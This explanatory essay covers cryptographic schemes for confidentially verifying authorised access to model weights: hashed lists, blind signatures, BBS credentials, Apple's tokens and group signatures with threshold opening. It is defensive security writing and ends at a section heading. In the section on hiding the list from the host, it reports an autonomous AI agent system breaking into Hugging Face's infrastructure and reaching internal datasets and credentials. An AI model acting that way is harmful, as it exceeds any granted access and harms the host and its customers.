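# Verifying authorised access to model weights while keeping the access list confidential

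## What has to be checked, and from whom the list is hidden

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning model learns in training. The weights and a much smaller description of the model's structure are enough to run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and others never share them. A developer can also approve certain laboratories, researchers or customers and have a hosting company deliver the weights only to them. The company must then be able to tell whether a requester is approved. Confidential verification of access lets the company do this without being able to read the developer's list of approved recipients.

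Access to model weights needs careful control because training a model costs far more than running it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Someone who copies the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model without restriction or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

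For a while, the leading developers did not distribute their model weights. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, and that outsiders used its most capable models over the network. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for more options between open and closed release. For frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but still offer clear scientific benefit, it suggests that a verified-access programme could allow only credentialed researchers to download the weights. Such a programme needs an access list and someone to enforce it.

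### The parties and an example

Verification involves four parties. The list-keeper decides whom to approve and holds the readable access list. This is usually the developer but sometimes a government office, as with the lists the US government approved in 2026. The host stores the weights and answers requests for them. A requester is anyone who asks the host for the weights, approved or not. An auditor is entitled to determine afterwards who obtained access.

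Suppose a developer approves 100 organisations for a model of one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is about one terabyte, and the developer stores it with a separate hosting company. One download at a gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. A cryptographic check that takes one second would add about a hundredth of one per cent to the wait. Methods too slow for a messaging app may therefore be usable here, but any method that sends the file twice would add more than two hours.

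A list of 100 is about the right size. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws in software, and extending access to about 150 more. Anthropic operates the model and does not give these partners its weights, so the programme helps in estimating the size of the list but is not a precedent for delivering weights.

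### Why a developer would hide the list

Once every member in the example has its copy, a thief could try to steal the weights from any of 102 places: the developer, the host and the hundred members. The developer and the host probably have good security, but some members will not, and a thief with the access list could pick one of them as a target. The thief may also be well resourced. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, is meant to protect against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Hardly any university could withstand such an operation, so a university's best protection may be that nobody knows it holds a copy.

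How much a published list helps an attacker is hard to establish. The usual precedent is SolarWinds, a maker of network-monitoring software that intruders corrupted in 2020. The company had a web page naming prominent clients, including the White House, the Pentagon and the Secret Service. Fortune (2020) reported that the company took the page down, and Claims Journal (2020) described customers annoyed at marketing that "might have made a target" of them. The company estimated that about 18,000 customers had installed the corrupted software, and security experts thought it unlikely that the intruders had penetrated most of those customers' systems. It is reasonable to suspect that the page helped the intruders choose among them, but this is conjecture.

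Exposure of customers is better documented. According to Techzine, a breach at Mixpanel, an outside firm that OpenAI used for web analytics on its developer platform, exposed the names, email addresses, approximate locations and organisation identifiers of platform users. OpenAI warned that attackers could use the data for phishing. A leaked access list for weights would be more useful to them, because they would know that each recipient expects messages from the developer and has something worth stealing. Government users also have reason for discretion, because an agency's approval for a model that finds software flaws hints at what the agency is doing. Researchers who study dangerous uses of a model may prefer not to publicise that work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants when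 it enlarged the Mythos group, and disclosed only that they came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications.

These are reasons to hide the list from the public. It should also be hidden from the host, because a host that can read the list is one more place from which it can leak. Zhang and Wang's *Formalizing Privacy-Enhanced Whitelists* (2026) starts from the concern that a verifier which needs the plain list to enforce it becomes a high-value target, where a single break-in exposes everything. Hugging Face, from which much of the field downloads its models, has had a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system got into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. At the time of the disclosure, the company was still working out whether the intrusion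 had touched partner or customer data. A host may also face a court order for its records, or sell its own models to organisations on the list.

However, keeping the list secret prevents outsiders from objecting to an unsuitable name on it, which is a large part of why the parties should include an auditor.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks for a confidential access list may want to hide the list from the host, from outsiders, or from the other members, or to hide which member is making a given request. A method can achieve any one of these goals and fail at the rest.

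Hiding the list from outsiders requires only an ordinary customer database with good security and a confidentiality clause. Anthropic's unnamed partners, for example, are known to the company that runs the model but not to the public.

Hiding the list from its own members is a separate problem, and some otherwise strong methods don't solve it. For example, a requester can prove that it owns one of 100 public keys without showing which, so the host cannot tell who is asking. But the requester needs all 100 keys to build the proof. If the keys can be traced to their owners, every member has the list, and so does the host.

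*Verifiable Member and Order Queries on a List in Zero-Knowledge* (2014) hides a list from the clients who query it but not from the server that holds it, although its title seems to describe the problem here. An owner gives the list to a server it does not trust, and the server answers a client's questions with proofs that disclose nothing about the rest of the list. Applied to weights, such a scheme would protect the members from a prying requester, but the host would still see the whole list.

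Hiding the requester can matter even when the access list is public. For example, a university in a consortium with public membership might want to conceal that it fetched a particular model in a particular week.

### What the host learns by watching

If the host can see who is requesting access, it can compile its own copy of the list, because anyone whose request succeeds is on it. The list-keeper can't prevent this by encrypting the list or never sending it to the host.

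The rate is easy to work out. Let each request come at random from one of the 100 members, independently of the others. The chance that a given request does not come from a given member is 1 − 1/100, so the chance that this member is still unseen after *k* requests is (1 − 1/100)^*k*. The number of members whom the host expects to have seen is therefore

100 × (1 − (1 − 1/100)^*k*).

After 100 requests, the host has seen about 63 of the 100 members, and after 300, about 95. It sees all 100 only after about 519 requests, on average.

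Real requests are not uniformly random. If a few members make most of the requests, the host learns the list more slowly, and it never learns of a member that makes none. If each of the 100 members downloads the file exactly once, the host has the complete list after 100 requests. Either way, the list-keeper cannot hide the list from the host for long without also hiding which member makes each request.

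Cryptography conceals only part of what could identify the member making a request. Public registers link a university's network addresses to its name, and the host can see one of those addresses for hours during a terabyte download. An invoice names whoever pays it. If a request arrives minutes after the developer tells a new member that it has been approved, the timing identifies that member. The useful measure of concealment is the size of the anonymity set, the group of members who could have made a given request. With perfect concealment, the set in the example has 100 members. If the address shows that the request came from Japan and three members are Japanese, the set has only three, however strong the cryptographic proof is.

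Each of these leaks has an ordinary remedy. The developer can pay the host a single bill for all members, and members can connect through a relay that hides their addresses and wait a random number of days before asking. The relay has the largest drawbacks, because it has to carry up to 100 terabytes and its operator can see the addresses hidden from the host.

### Why a list of hashed names fails

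An engineer's first idea is often to give the host a list of hashed names. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. The same input always produces the same number, and there is no practical way to recover the input from the output. The list-keeper would hash the 100 names and send the host the results. When a requester gives its name, the host would hash it and look for a match.

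The scheme fails because the host can hash names too. It needs only a list of every organisation that might want the model, and a million names is a generous estimate. At a billion hashes a second, testing them all takes about a millisecond. Hash functions designed for storing passwords are deliberately slow, and one that takes a tenth of a second per name would lengthen the search to about 28 hours. A hundred processors would cut that to 17 minutes.

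Mixing a different random value, a salt, into each name before hashing does not stop the host from guessing names, because the host needs the salts to check honest requesters. Salting makes guessing 100 times more work, since the host must try each candidate against each of the 100 entries, but it also makes an honest check up to 100 times slower.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warn companies against the same mistake, treating hashed email addresses and phone numbers as anonymous. They cite a 2012 demonstration that a computer could recover a hashed Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee, and say it would now take seconds. In a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, the FTC alleged that the company had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would match them to its users. In all these cases, hashing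 failed to hide the data because the inputs came from a set small enough to search, not because the hash function was flawed.

Hashing works if the hashed value cannot be guessed. The list-keeper gives each member a random 128-bit number and sends the host only the hashes of those numbers. At a billion guesses a second, finding a number would take around 10^22 years. The host holds 100 hashes that don't reveal who the members are, but it can still recognise a member's number when it arrives. Two requests are unlinkable if the host cannot tell whether the same member made both. This scheme does not provide unlinkability, because a member presents the same number every time. One careless connection from the member's own network therefore lets the host attach the member's name to all their other requests, past and future.

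### Encryption, signatures, commitments and proofs

Better schemes combine hashing with a few other tools.

In public-key encryption, each party has a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Because this is slow, a sender encrypts a terabyte-sized file with an ordinary secret key of perhaps 32 bytes and uses public-key encryption only to deliver that key.

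To make a digital signature, the signer computes a value from a message and its private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signer produced the value and that the message has not changed since. With signatures, the host does not need a list. The list-keeper signs a statement for each member, "the holder of this key may have the weights", and the host checks the signature and makes the requester show that it holds the key. The signed statement is called a credential. The host learns nothing about members who have not yet asked for the weights, but it learns a good deal about those who have, because an ordinary credential is as recognisable on each use as the random number was.

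A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Its maker can create one by hashing the data together with a long random value and publishing only the hash. Without the random value, nobody can test guesses at the data, as they could if a name were hashed alone. To open the commitment, the maker reveals both the data and the random value. Nobody can feasibly find a second pair with the same hash, so the maker cannot change the data after publishing the hash.

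A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose *g* and *y* are public numbers and a prover claims to know a secret *x* with *y* = *g*^*x*, in arithmetic modulo a large prime where nobody can feasibly compute *x* from *y*. In Claus Schnorr's protocol, the prover picks a random *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*. The verifier replies with a random number *c*. The prover answers with *s* = *r* + *cx*, and the verifier checks that *g*^*s* equals *t* × *y*^*c*.

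A prover who can answer two different challenges *c* and *c′* for the same *t* can compute *x* by subtracting one answer from the other and dividing by *c* − *c′*. A prover who does not know *x* can therefore prepare an answer to at most one challenge, and will almost surely receive a different one. If the verifier picks *c* at random, as it should, it gains nothing from the exchange that it could not have produced alone, since it could choose *s* and *c* first and calculate a *t* to fit. In practice, the prover often computes *c* by hashing *t* and the statement, which reduces the exchange to a single message.

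A requester can use a membership proof to show that they are on the access list. The statement they prove might be "I hold a valid signature from the list-keeper" or "one of these 100 commitments is mine". If the proof is zero-knowledge, it need not reveal which member is giving it.

### Three forms of delivery

How often the host must check anything depends on what the member receives.

With a plain download, the host checks the member's authorisation once and the member keeps a copy of the file. Members have good reasons to want their own copy. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) notes that users worry about privacy and availability when they can reach a model only through its developer's interface. However, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the operator of a hosted model can take measures such as monitoring usage, limiting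 its rate, revoking access and updating safeguards, but can do none of these for a downloaded copy. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and nobody can recall it. A licence is a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

A second form is to deliver encrypted weights and release the key separately, for a limited time. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a file format for this. It encrypts each tensor (a block of weights) under its own random key and encrypts those keys under a master key. The file's header stays readable and carries the access policy, with a digital signature against tampering. Anyone may store or copy the file, even on a public site, because a separate service, the key broker, decides who gets the key.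 If the developer keeps the list and runs the broker itself, the host needs no list and performs no check. This may be enough for some developers, but they must keep the broker running to answer every key request. The host can also still see who downloads the file, which suggests who is authorised, since few people will download a terabyte they cannot read. If the developer hires another company to run the broker, that company must check access, and the list has to be hidden from it instead of from the host.

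The time limit is also weak against an approved member who keeps the decrypted weights after the permission expires, because Zhu and colleagues defend against an adversary who has the file but lacks the key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes to close that gap with hardware. The member's device has an enclave, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The vendor's licensing server checks a signed hardware statement from the device and then encrypts the weight key so that only that device can open it. The licence contains the device's hardware identifier, so it does not work if copied to another machine. But that identifier works much like a name, so the measure that stops a member from sharing the weights also lets the licensing server identify which machine is asking.

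In the third form the weights stay with an operator, and members send inputs and receive outputs. The operator can cut a member off at any moment, but its control can fail if any one route to the model is poorly secured. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

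The forms that preserve more control also require members to return more often. A member that downloads the plain file identifies itself once. If keys expire weekly, every active member returns to the broker each week. If 100 members each open ten sessions a day with a hosted model, the operator handles 1,000 requests a day. By the formula above, an operator that sees names can expect to learn almost the whole list within the first day.

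## 1983 to 2001: credentials that prove approval without a name

The host needs only the list-keeper's public key to check a signed credential, but it can recognise an ordinary credential each time the holder returns. The list-keeper has also seen every ordinary credential it signed. If the two compare records, they can trace each download to a member, and so can a thief who obtains both sets. Cryptographers had ways to fix both problems by 2001.

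### Blind signatures

The earlier remedy came from work on electronic money. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, Chaum (1983) looked for a payment system that would address worries about both privacy and crime. In his scheme, a bank signs digital banknotes without seeing them. When a shop deposits a note, the bank recognises its own signature but cannot tell which customer withdrew the note. *Blind Signature System* (Chaum, 1984) gave the first working functions for this scheme.

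The method uses RSA signatures. The signer publishes a modulus *n*, which is the product of two secret primes, and a public exponent *e*. It keeps a private exponent *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, modulo *n*. Take *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27. (A real modulus has about 600 digits.)

Suppose a member wants a signature on the message 2. It picks a blinding factor, 3, and computes 2 × 3^3 = 54. It sends 54 to the list-keeper and proves its identity. The list-keeper finds the member's name on the access list and signs by computing 54^27 modulo 55. The result is 54, because 54 is the same as −1 modulo 55 and an odd power of −1 is −1. The member divides by its blinding factor and gets 18, which is the list-keeper's signature on 2. The division works because (*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r*, which leaves one factor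 of *r* to remove. To check the signature, the host computes 18^3 = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55.

The list-keeper has seen only the number 54, which fits other messages equally well. The message 7 with blinding factor 53 also produces 54, since 53^3 leaves 47 when divided by 55, and 7 × 47 leaves 54. Every message that shares no factor with 55 has exactly one blinding factor that produces 54, so no amount of computing power can identify the right message. Chaum concluded that even a bank and a shop working together would learn nothing from the protocol about who had paid. Likewise, a host that stored every request for decades could not identify the messages later with a faster computer.

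To use this for weights, each member would generate a long random serial number and get the list-keeper's blind signature on a hash of it. The member would later send the serial number and signature to the host through a relay. The host would check the signature, confirm that nobody had used the number before, and deliver the file. In the digital cash described in Scientific American, the bank likewise checks each note against a list of spent ones.

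The list-keeper cannot see the message it signs, so it cannot confirm a model name or an expiry date inside it. The key itself has to indicate the model and the expiry date. For example, the list-keeper could use one key pair for one model and one month, and tell the host to stop accepting that key when the month ends. It must also use the same key for everyone. A dishonest list-keeper could tell members apart by signing each member's token with a different key, so members need a way to confirm that they have the same public key.

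Timing can also weaken anonymity. If only eight of the 100 members have collected their tokens when a download takes place, anyone who sees the list-keeper's records can narrow the downloader down to those eight. The list-keeper can avoid this by having all members collect their tokens before the host opens for requests.

Blind signatures are now routine. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a version whose output verifies as a standard RSA signature, so a host can check it with existing software. But each token is good for only one use, because showing its serial number twice links the two requests. A member who returns every week for a new decryption key would need 52 tokens a year.

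### Credentials for repeated use

Chaum's *Security Without Identification* extended the idea from payments to dealings with organisations in general. For years, practical schemes of this kind still required a new signature for each unlinkable use. In 2001, *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, presented the first practical credential that a member could show any number of times without going back to the issuer or making the showings linkable.

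The member in this system never shows the signature. It proves in zero knowledge that it has one. The credential is a pair of numbers *v* and *q* that satisfy

*v*^*q* = *a*^*x* × *b*^*s* × *z* (modulo *n*).

The list-keeper publishes *a*, *b*, *z* and *n*. The member chooses a secret key *x*, and the random number *s* hides it. The list-keeper receives only the product *a*^*x* × *b*^*s*, with a proof that the member formed it correctly. It then signs *x* without learning it, by picking a prime *q* and computing *v*, which requires the secret factors of *n*.

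To request the weights, the member sends the host a disguised form of *v* and uses an extension of Schnorr's protocol to prove that it knows numbers satisfying the equation. The member uses new random values each time, so two requests share nothing the host could use to link them. Even a list-keeper that remembers every *v* and *q* cannot match them to a request.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya calculated that with a 1,024-bit modulus the proof takes three rounds of messages and about 22 exponentiations on each side, and that a credential and its pseudonym occupy about 4,000 bits. That modulus is too short by present standards, and a longer one might make the proof ten times slower, but a modern processor would still finish in under a second.

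A credential can also carry attributes, such as the name of the model, an expiry date and the member's country. Each attribute adds a factor to the right-hand side of the equation. With selective disclosure, the member reveals some attributes and proves that the rest exist without revealing them. The host might see the model's name and the expiry date but not the country. The list-keeper must still choose the visible attributes carefully, because they can narrow down who the member is. If three of 100 credentials expire on 30 November and the rest in December, anyone showing the November date is one of three members.

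### The BBS equation

The version of this idea that is now closest to a common specification is BBS, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, whose work on group signatures it came from. Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2025), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*, set it out as a draft for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which studies longer-term questions about internet protocols. Apart from a term that ties the signature to its context, a BBS signature on messages *m*₁ to *m*_L is a pair (*A*, *u*) with

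*A*^(*k*+*u*) = *g* × *h*₁^*m*₁ × *h*₂^*m*₂ × … × *h*_L^*m*_L.

Here *k* is the list-keeper's private key, *u* is a number the list-keeper generates for this signature, and *g* and the *h*s are public. The arithmetic uses an elliptic curve that supports pairings, which let anyone check certain relations between exponents without knowing the exponents. The signature is 80 bytes long, however many messages it covers.

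To show the credential, the member chooses a random *r* and computes *A*′ = *A*^*r*, which is different every time. The member also computes *C* = *M*^*r* × *A*′^(−*u*), where *M* is the right-hand side of the earlier equation. If the signature is valid, *C* equals *A*′^*k*, although the member does not know *k*. The host checks that equality using a pairing and the list-keeper's public key. The member then proves in zero knowledge that it knows an *r*, a *u* and hidden messages that satisfy the formula for *C*. The host learns that the list-keeper signed the messages the member chose to disclose, together with some others.

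One of the hidden messages should be a secret key that even the list-keeper never sees. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), a separate draft dated 26 June, supports this by letting the signer sign messages without seeing them.

The BBS specification is still a draft. The record for the IRTF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026) lists revision 10, dated 8 January 2026, which was due to expire on 12 July. It lists no number in the RFC series, where finished internet documents are published. The draft's intended status is informational, so publication would give developers a stable reference but would not make BBS an official internet standard.

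### Why ring signatures do not fit

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced ring signatures in 2001. They imagined a senior White House official who wants to leak a secret and prove that it comes from a senior official, without revealing which one. The official needs only the other officials' public keys, not their help or a credential.

For each of the other people in the group, the signer picks a random number and applies that person's public key to it. The results, including the signer's own, must combine to a required total, so the signer works out what their own result has to be and uses their private key to find the number that produces it. The signature consists of one number per person. A verifier applies each person's public key to the matching number and checks the total, but cannot tell which number was found with a private key.

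With 100 members, such a signature would be about 26 kilobytes, which is negligible next to a terabyte of weights. But the host needs all 100 public keys to check the signature, and if the members use those keys elsewhere, the host could work out who is on the access list.

Members could create new keys for this purpose, and only the list-keeper would know whose key is whose. The host would then hold 100 keys without names, though it would still see the size of the list and every addition and removal. This works, but a BBS credential hides more and gives the host only one key to store. Ring signatures are attractive mainly because nobody has to approve the group, but somebody has to approve who can access the weights anyway.

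### Privacy Pass and Apple's tokens

Websites already use blind signatures on a large scale through Privacy Pass. IETF's *Privacy Pass Authentication* (2022), a draft from the main standards body for internet protocols, describes tokens that let a visitor prove they passed an issuer's check, such as logging in or solving a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The website that accepts a token cannot link it to the occasion when the issuer granted it. *Challenge*, an exercise for developers using Apple's systems, describes a version in which the website chooses an issuer it trusts, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, and checks tokens with that issuer's public key. Similarly, a host of model weights would trust the list-keeper to issue tokens and would check them with the list-keeper's public key.

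A token with a 2,048-bit RSA signature takes up only 354 bytes: two for the type, 96 for three 32-byte fields and 256 for the signature.

Apple uses the same kind of token to control access to an AI model in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, can ever see the user's data. Apple therefore needs to know that a request comes from an eligible device without knowing whose device it is.

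*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple's system authorises a device's requests. The device identifies itself to an identity service, which blindly signs a long-lived token. The device then connects through a relay run by another company, which hides its network address, and presents the long-lived token to a second service. That service limits how many tokens each device may have and returns a batch of one-time tokens, also blindly signed. Each request to the model carries an unencrypted one-time token, which a gateway checks, and the encrypted long-lived token, for the computer that runs the model.

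Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, measured the system in use and found that a device keeps about 50 one-time tokens, which expire after roughly 12 hours, while the long-lived token lasts several days. A user who exhausts the daily allowance has to wait about a day for more. The tokens contain no expiry date and lapse when Apple retires the key that signed them. A list-keeper signing blind would have to expire tokens the same way.

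Apple's tokens authorise a computation, and Privacy Pass tokens authorise a visit to a website. Neither system releases model weights, and neither protects a short list of names, since anyone with a suitable device can qualify. A member in the example also has at most 99 others to hide among, far fewer than an Apple user has.

Apple's system is designed to accept each token only once, but Dittmar and colleagues found that they could reuse a spent token between two and five times before the service refused it. Preventing reuse requires every gateway to have an immediately updated record of the tokens the others have accepted, which is difficult for a service of Apple's size. A reused token takes up a little of Apple's computing time, but if it authorised downloads of model weights, it could put up to five extra copies of the model into circulation. A host with 100 members can avoid this by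 keeping a single record of used tokens and checking it before each download.

The researchers also found that Apple derives part of each one-time token from the long-lived token and a random salt. Anyone who has all three values can tell which requests belong together, though Apple limits this danger by giving all three only to the computer that processes the request. A developer who uses blind signatures to control access to weights would have to examine the rest of the message as carefully as the signature.

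### Loans, thefts and forged approvals

A credential proves that the list-keeper approved somebody, but not that the person presenting it is the one approved. An honest member, a friend of that member and a thief can all give the host the same valid proof.

Earlier researchers had suggested discouraging loans by tying the credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the member's bank account, so that anyone who borrows the credential also gets access to the account. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya added a deterrent that works within the system, where borrowing one of a member's credentials gives access to all the others. Their method increases the computation needed to set up a pseudonym to about 200 exponentiations, which is practical for 100 members. But a laboratory approved for a single model has no other credentials to lose, and few institutions would risk their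 bank account for one download. Both deterrents also make theft worse, because a thief who steals one credential also gets the bank account or the member's other credentials.

How much credential lending matters depends on how members get access to the model. A member that has downloaded the unencrypted weights can copy the file for a friend, so preventing it from lending its credential achieves little. If the model is hosted or decryption keys are issued weekly, lending the credential gives the friend continuing access, which the member could not provide with a single copy.

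Token theft is a practical problem even for Apple. Zhou and colleagues copied tokens from one Mac to another and found that they worked there, and that their use counted against the first Mac's allowance. The owner could not cancel them. Dittmar and colleagues also swapped tokens between two Macs, and the service accepted them even when the one-time tokens and the long-lived token came from different machines, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have prevented this. In response to the report by Zhou and colleagues, Apple moved the tokens to better-protected storage in macOS 26.2. The researchers consider this a partial fix because an attacker might still bypass the new access check or find the tokens in the computer's memory or network traffic. Apple was preparing further patches.

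The stronger remedy is to bind the credential to a key inside a chip that never releases the key. The host then accepts a request only if the chip takes part in the proof. An ordinary signature from the chip would identify the machine, so the member has to prove that the right chip took part without revealing which one. *Bound BBS Signatures* (2023), an early draft, describes how to tie a BBS credential to a separate key so that the proof requires both. A thief who copies the credential then can't use it without the chip, but an intruder who controls the member's computer can still use the chip through it. If the model is hosted, the intruder has access only while the intrusion lasts, but if the weights can be downloaded, a single successful intrusion is enough to take a copy.

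A thief who steals the list-keeper's signing key can do more damage than one who steals a credential, because the key lets the thief approve anyone and the host has no list to check for extra names. With one-time tokens, the list-keeper can tell the host how many it has issued. If it issued 100 and the host sees a 101st, somebody has forged one, though the forger may already have the weights by then. If credentials can be used repeatedly, the host can't count them this way.

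Threshold issuing divides the signing key among several offices so that no single office holds all of it. In the small RSA example, the private exponent 27 could be split into 10 and 17. One office computes 54^10, which is 1 modulo 55, and the other computes 54^17, which is 54. Multiplying the two gives 54, the same blind signature as before, and neither office could have produced it alone. More elaborate versions let any three of five offices sign, so that one can be offline. Threshold issuing protects against forgery only if each office checks the applicant itself, which requires knowing who is approved. It therefore makes forgery harder but increases the number of parties that could leak the list.

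The remaining defence is to limit what any one credential can do. *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, by Chaum, Fiat and Naor, presents a design for digital coins that keep their owner anonymous unless the owner spends one twice. Schnorr's protocol offers a simple way to get this effect. The member fixes the protocol's random value *r* when the list-keeper issues the credential. At each use, the host sends a new challenge *c* and the member answers with *s* = *r* + *cx*, where *x* is the member's secret key. If *r* = 5 and *x* = 7, the challenges 2 and 3 produce the answers 19 and 26. Either answer alone hides *x*, but subtracting 19 from 26 gives 7, which is *x*.

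A limit above one requires a counter. The member computes a tag *g*^(1/(*x*+*i*)), where *x* is its secret key and *i* is the number of the request, and proves in zero knowledge that *i* is no larger than the limit. If the limit is two downloads a month, a third request has to reuse an earlier tag, and the host rejects it. Using a different *g* each month resets the count. Internet drafts from 2025 for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials use this approach, so a borrowed or stolen credential works for only a few requests. In those drafts, however, checking a credential requires the issuer's secret key, so a host checking credentials for weights could also approve anyone it liked.

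## 1991 to 2023: finding out afterwards who had access

Anonymous credentials also hide the identity of a member that breaks the rules. If the weights turn up at an unapproved company, the developer will want to know which of its 100 members downloaded them. A host that accepts BBS credentials can confirm only that every request came from a member. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since 1991, and their usual answer is to include the member's name in each request, encrypted so that the host can store it but not read it.

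### Group signatures

Chaum and van Heyst (1991), in *Group Signatures*, proposed a signature that only members of a group can make. Anyone who receives one can check that a member signed it, but not which member. If necessary, somebody can open the signature, which means recovering the signer's name.

*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) set out the construction that later work treats as standard. Applied to weights, the construction requires a member to prove that it holds a valid credential, encrypt its name with an opener's public key, and prove that the encrypted name matches the one in the credential.

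ElGamal encryption shows how this works. Take arithmetic modulo 23 with *g* = 2. (Real systems use far larger numbers.) The opener picks a private key, 4, and publishes 2^4 = 16. Member number 7 writes its name as 2^7, which is 13 modulo 23. It then picks a random *k* = 3 and computes 2^3 = 8 and 13 × 16^3 = 3, so the encrypted name is the pair (8, 3). To decrypt it, the opener computes 8^4 = 2 and divides 3 by 2, which gives 13 because 13 × 2 = 26 = 3 modulo 23. A table of members shows that 13 belongs to member 7. The host could identify a hashed name by hashing all 100 names and looking for a match, but encrypting all 100 names would not produce a match because the random *k* makes every encryption different.

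Suppose the host asked only for a valid credential and an encrypted name. Member 7 could prove that it holds a credential, encrypt 2^5 instead of 2^7, and take the weights. The opener would later accuse member 5. The last proof prevents this by tying the credential to the encryption. The member's number, *x*, appears in both, and the member proves it knows *x* with a Schnorr-style answer, *s* = *r* + *cx*. The host requires the same *s* to satisfy both checks, so the member has to use the same number in each.

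Bellare and colleagues replaced a long list of informal requirements with two tests. A scheme passes the anonymity test if an attacker who has every member's secret key, and can have other signatures opened, still cannot tell which of two members made a given signature. It passes the traceability test if a coalition of members that has also stolen the opening key cannot make a signature that opens to someone outside the coalition or to nobody.

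The encryption must resist an attacker who can have other messages decrypted, and plain ElGamal does not. A host that wants to identify the sender of (8, 3) could double the second number and submit (8, 6) as a suspicious request. The opener would decrypt it to 3, which is 2^8, and the host would subtract one from the exponent to get member 7. Attaching a suitable proof to each request prevents this, because the opener checks the proof before decrypting and the host cannot make one for the altered pair.

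Bellare and colleagues said their construction was meant to show that such a scheme was possible, not to be practical. A year later, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004), in *Short Group Signatures*, reduced the signature to about the size of an RSA signature of equal security.

### One download, from request to opening

Suppose the developer, an outside auditor and a law firm share the opening key so that any two of them can open an entry. The key is 4, which is the value of the line 4 + 3*z* at *z* = 0. The three parties hold the line's values at *z* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Any two of them can work out the line from their two points and so recover the key. A real scheme uses modular arithmetic, in which a single point is consistent with every possible key.

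Member 7 connects to the host through a relay. The host sends a random challenge with the model's name and the date. The member replies with its encrypted name, (8, 3), and its proof, which incorporates the challenge so that nobody can reuse the proof. The host checks the proof against the public keys of the list-keeper and the opener. It writes entry 41 in its log, with the time, the model, the challenge, the encrypted name and the proof, and then sends the file. The host should not record the network address, or the log will identify members without any opening.

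Six months later, police find a record of download 41 on a computer at an unapproved company. The auditor and the developer agree to open the entry, and each checks the proof. The developer uses its share to compute 8^7, which leaves 12, and the auditor computes 8^10, which leaves 3. They combine the results as 12² ÷ 3 = 48, which leaves 2. This is the same as 8^4, because 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 13, which identifies member 7. Neither party has reconstructed the key, so neither can open entry 42 alone.

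Because an opener might lie about who signed, Bellare and colleagues have it publish the name with a proof that anyone can check. They also separate the key for admitting members from the key for opening, because someone who can admit members could invent one and sign as that member. If entry 41 opened to a number that was not on the access list, the suspects would be the list-keeper and anyone who might have stolen its signing key.

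### Can an opener identify everyone in secret?

The main objection to group signatures is that the opener can decrypt names on its own computer without leaving a trace in the host's log. An opener with a copy of the log could name every past requester in an afternoon, and a court could order it to. A large quantum computer could also break ElGamal and reveal every name in an old log, a risk that Chaum's blindly signed tokens don't have.

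Splitting the key means two parties must collude to misuse it. Requiring all three would be safer, but then one lost share would end all audits. The parties' independence matters more than their number, so a law firm that works mainly for the developer adds little protection.

The parties can also publish a record of each opening, with the entry number, the date and the grounds but not the name. A member that has kept its encrypted names can recognise its own entry and learn that somebody has identified it. Two colluding parties could leave an opening out of the record. This would be harder if each share were kept in a tamper-resistant device that decrypts an entry only after the request to open it appears in the public record.

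Written rules can limit the grounds for opening an entry, for example to evidence of a leak or a court order, but they depend on the parties that hold shares of the opening key to obey them. An expiry date is a firmer limit, because if the parties create a new opening key each month and destroy their shares of it after two years, no later owner or government can use those shares to open the older entries. Electronic coins that reveal who spent them twice need no opener, but no formula can detect that a member has given the weights to a competitor.

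If the developer only wants to hide the list from the host, it can reasonably keep the whole opening key, since it already knows who is approved. Members may still object, because the developer could then learn from the log who downloaded what and when.

### Larch's encrypted records

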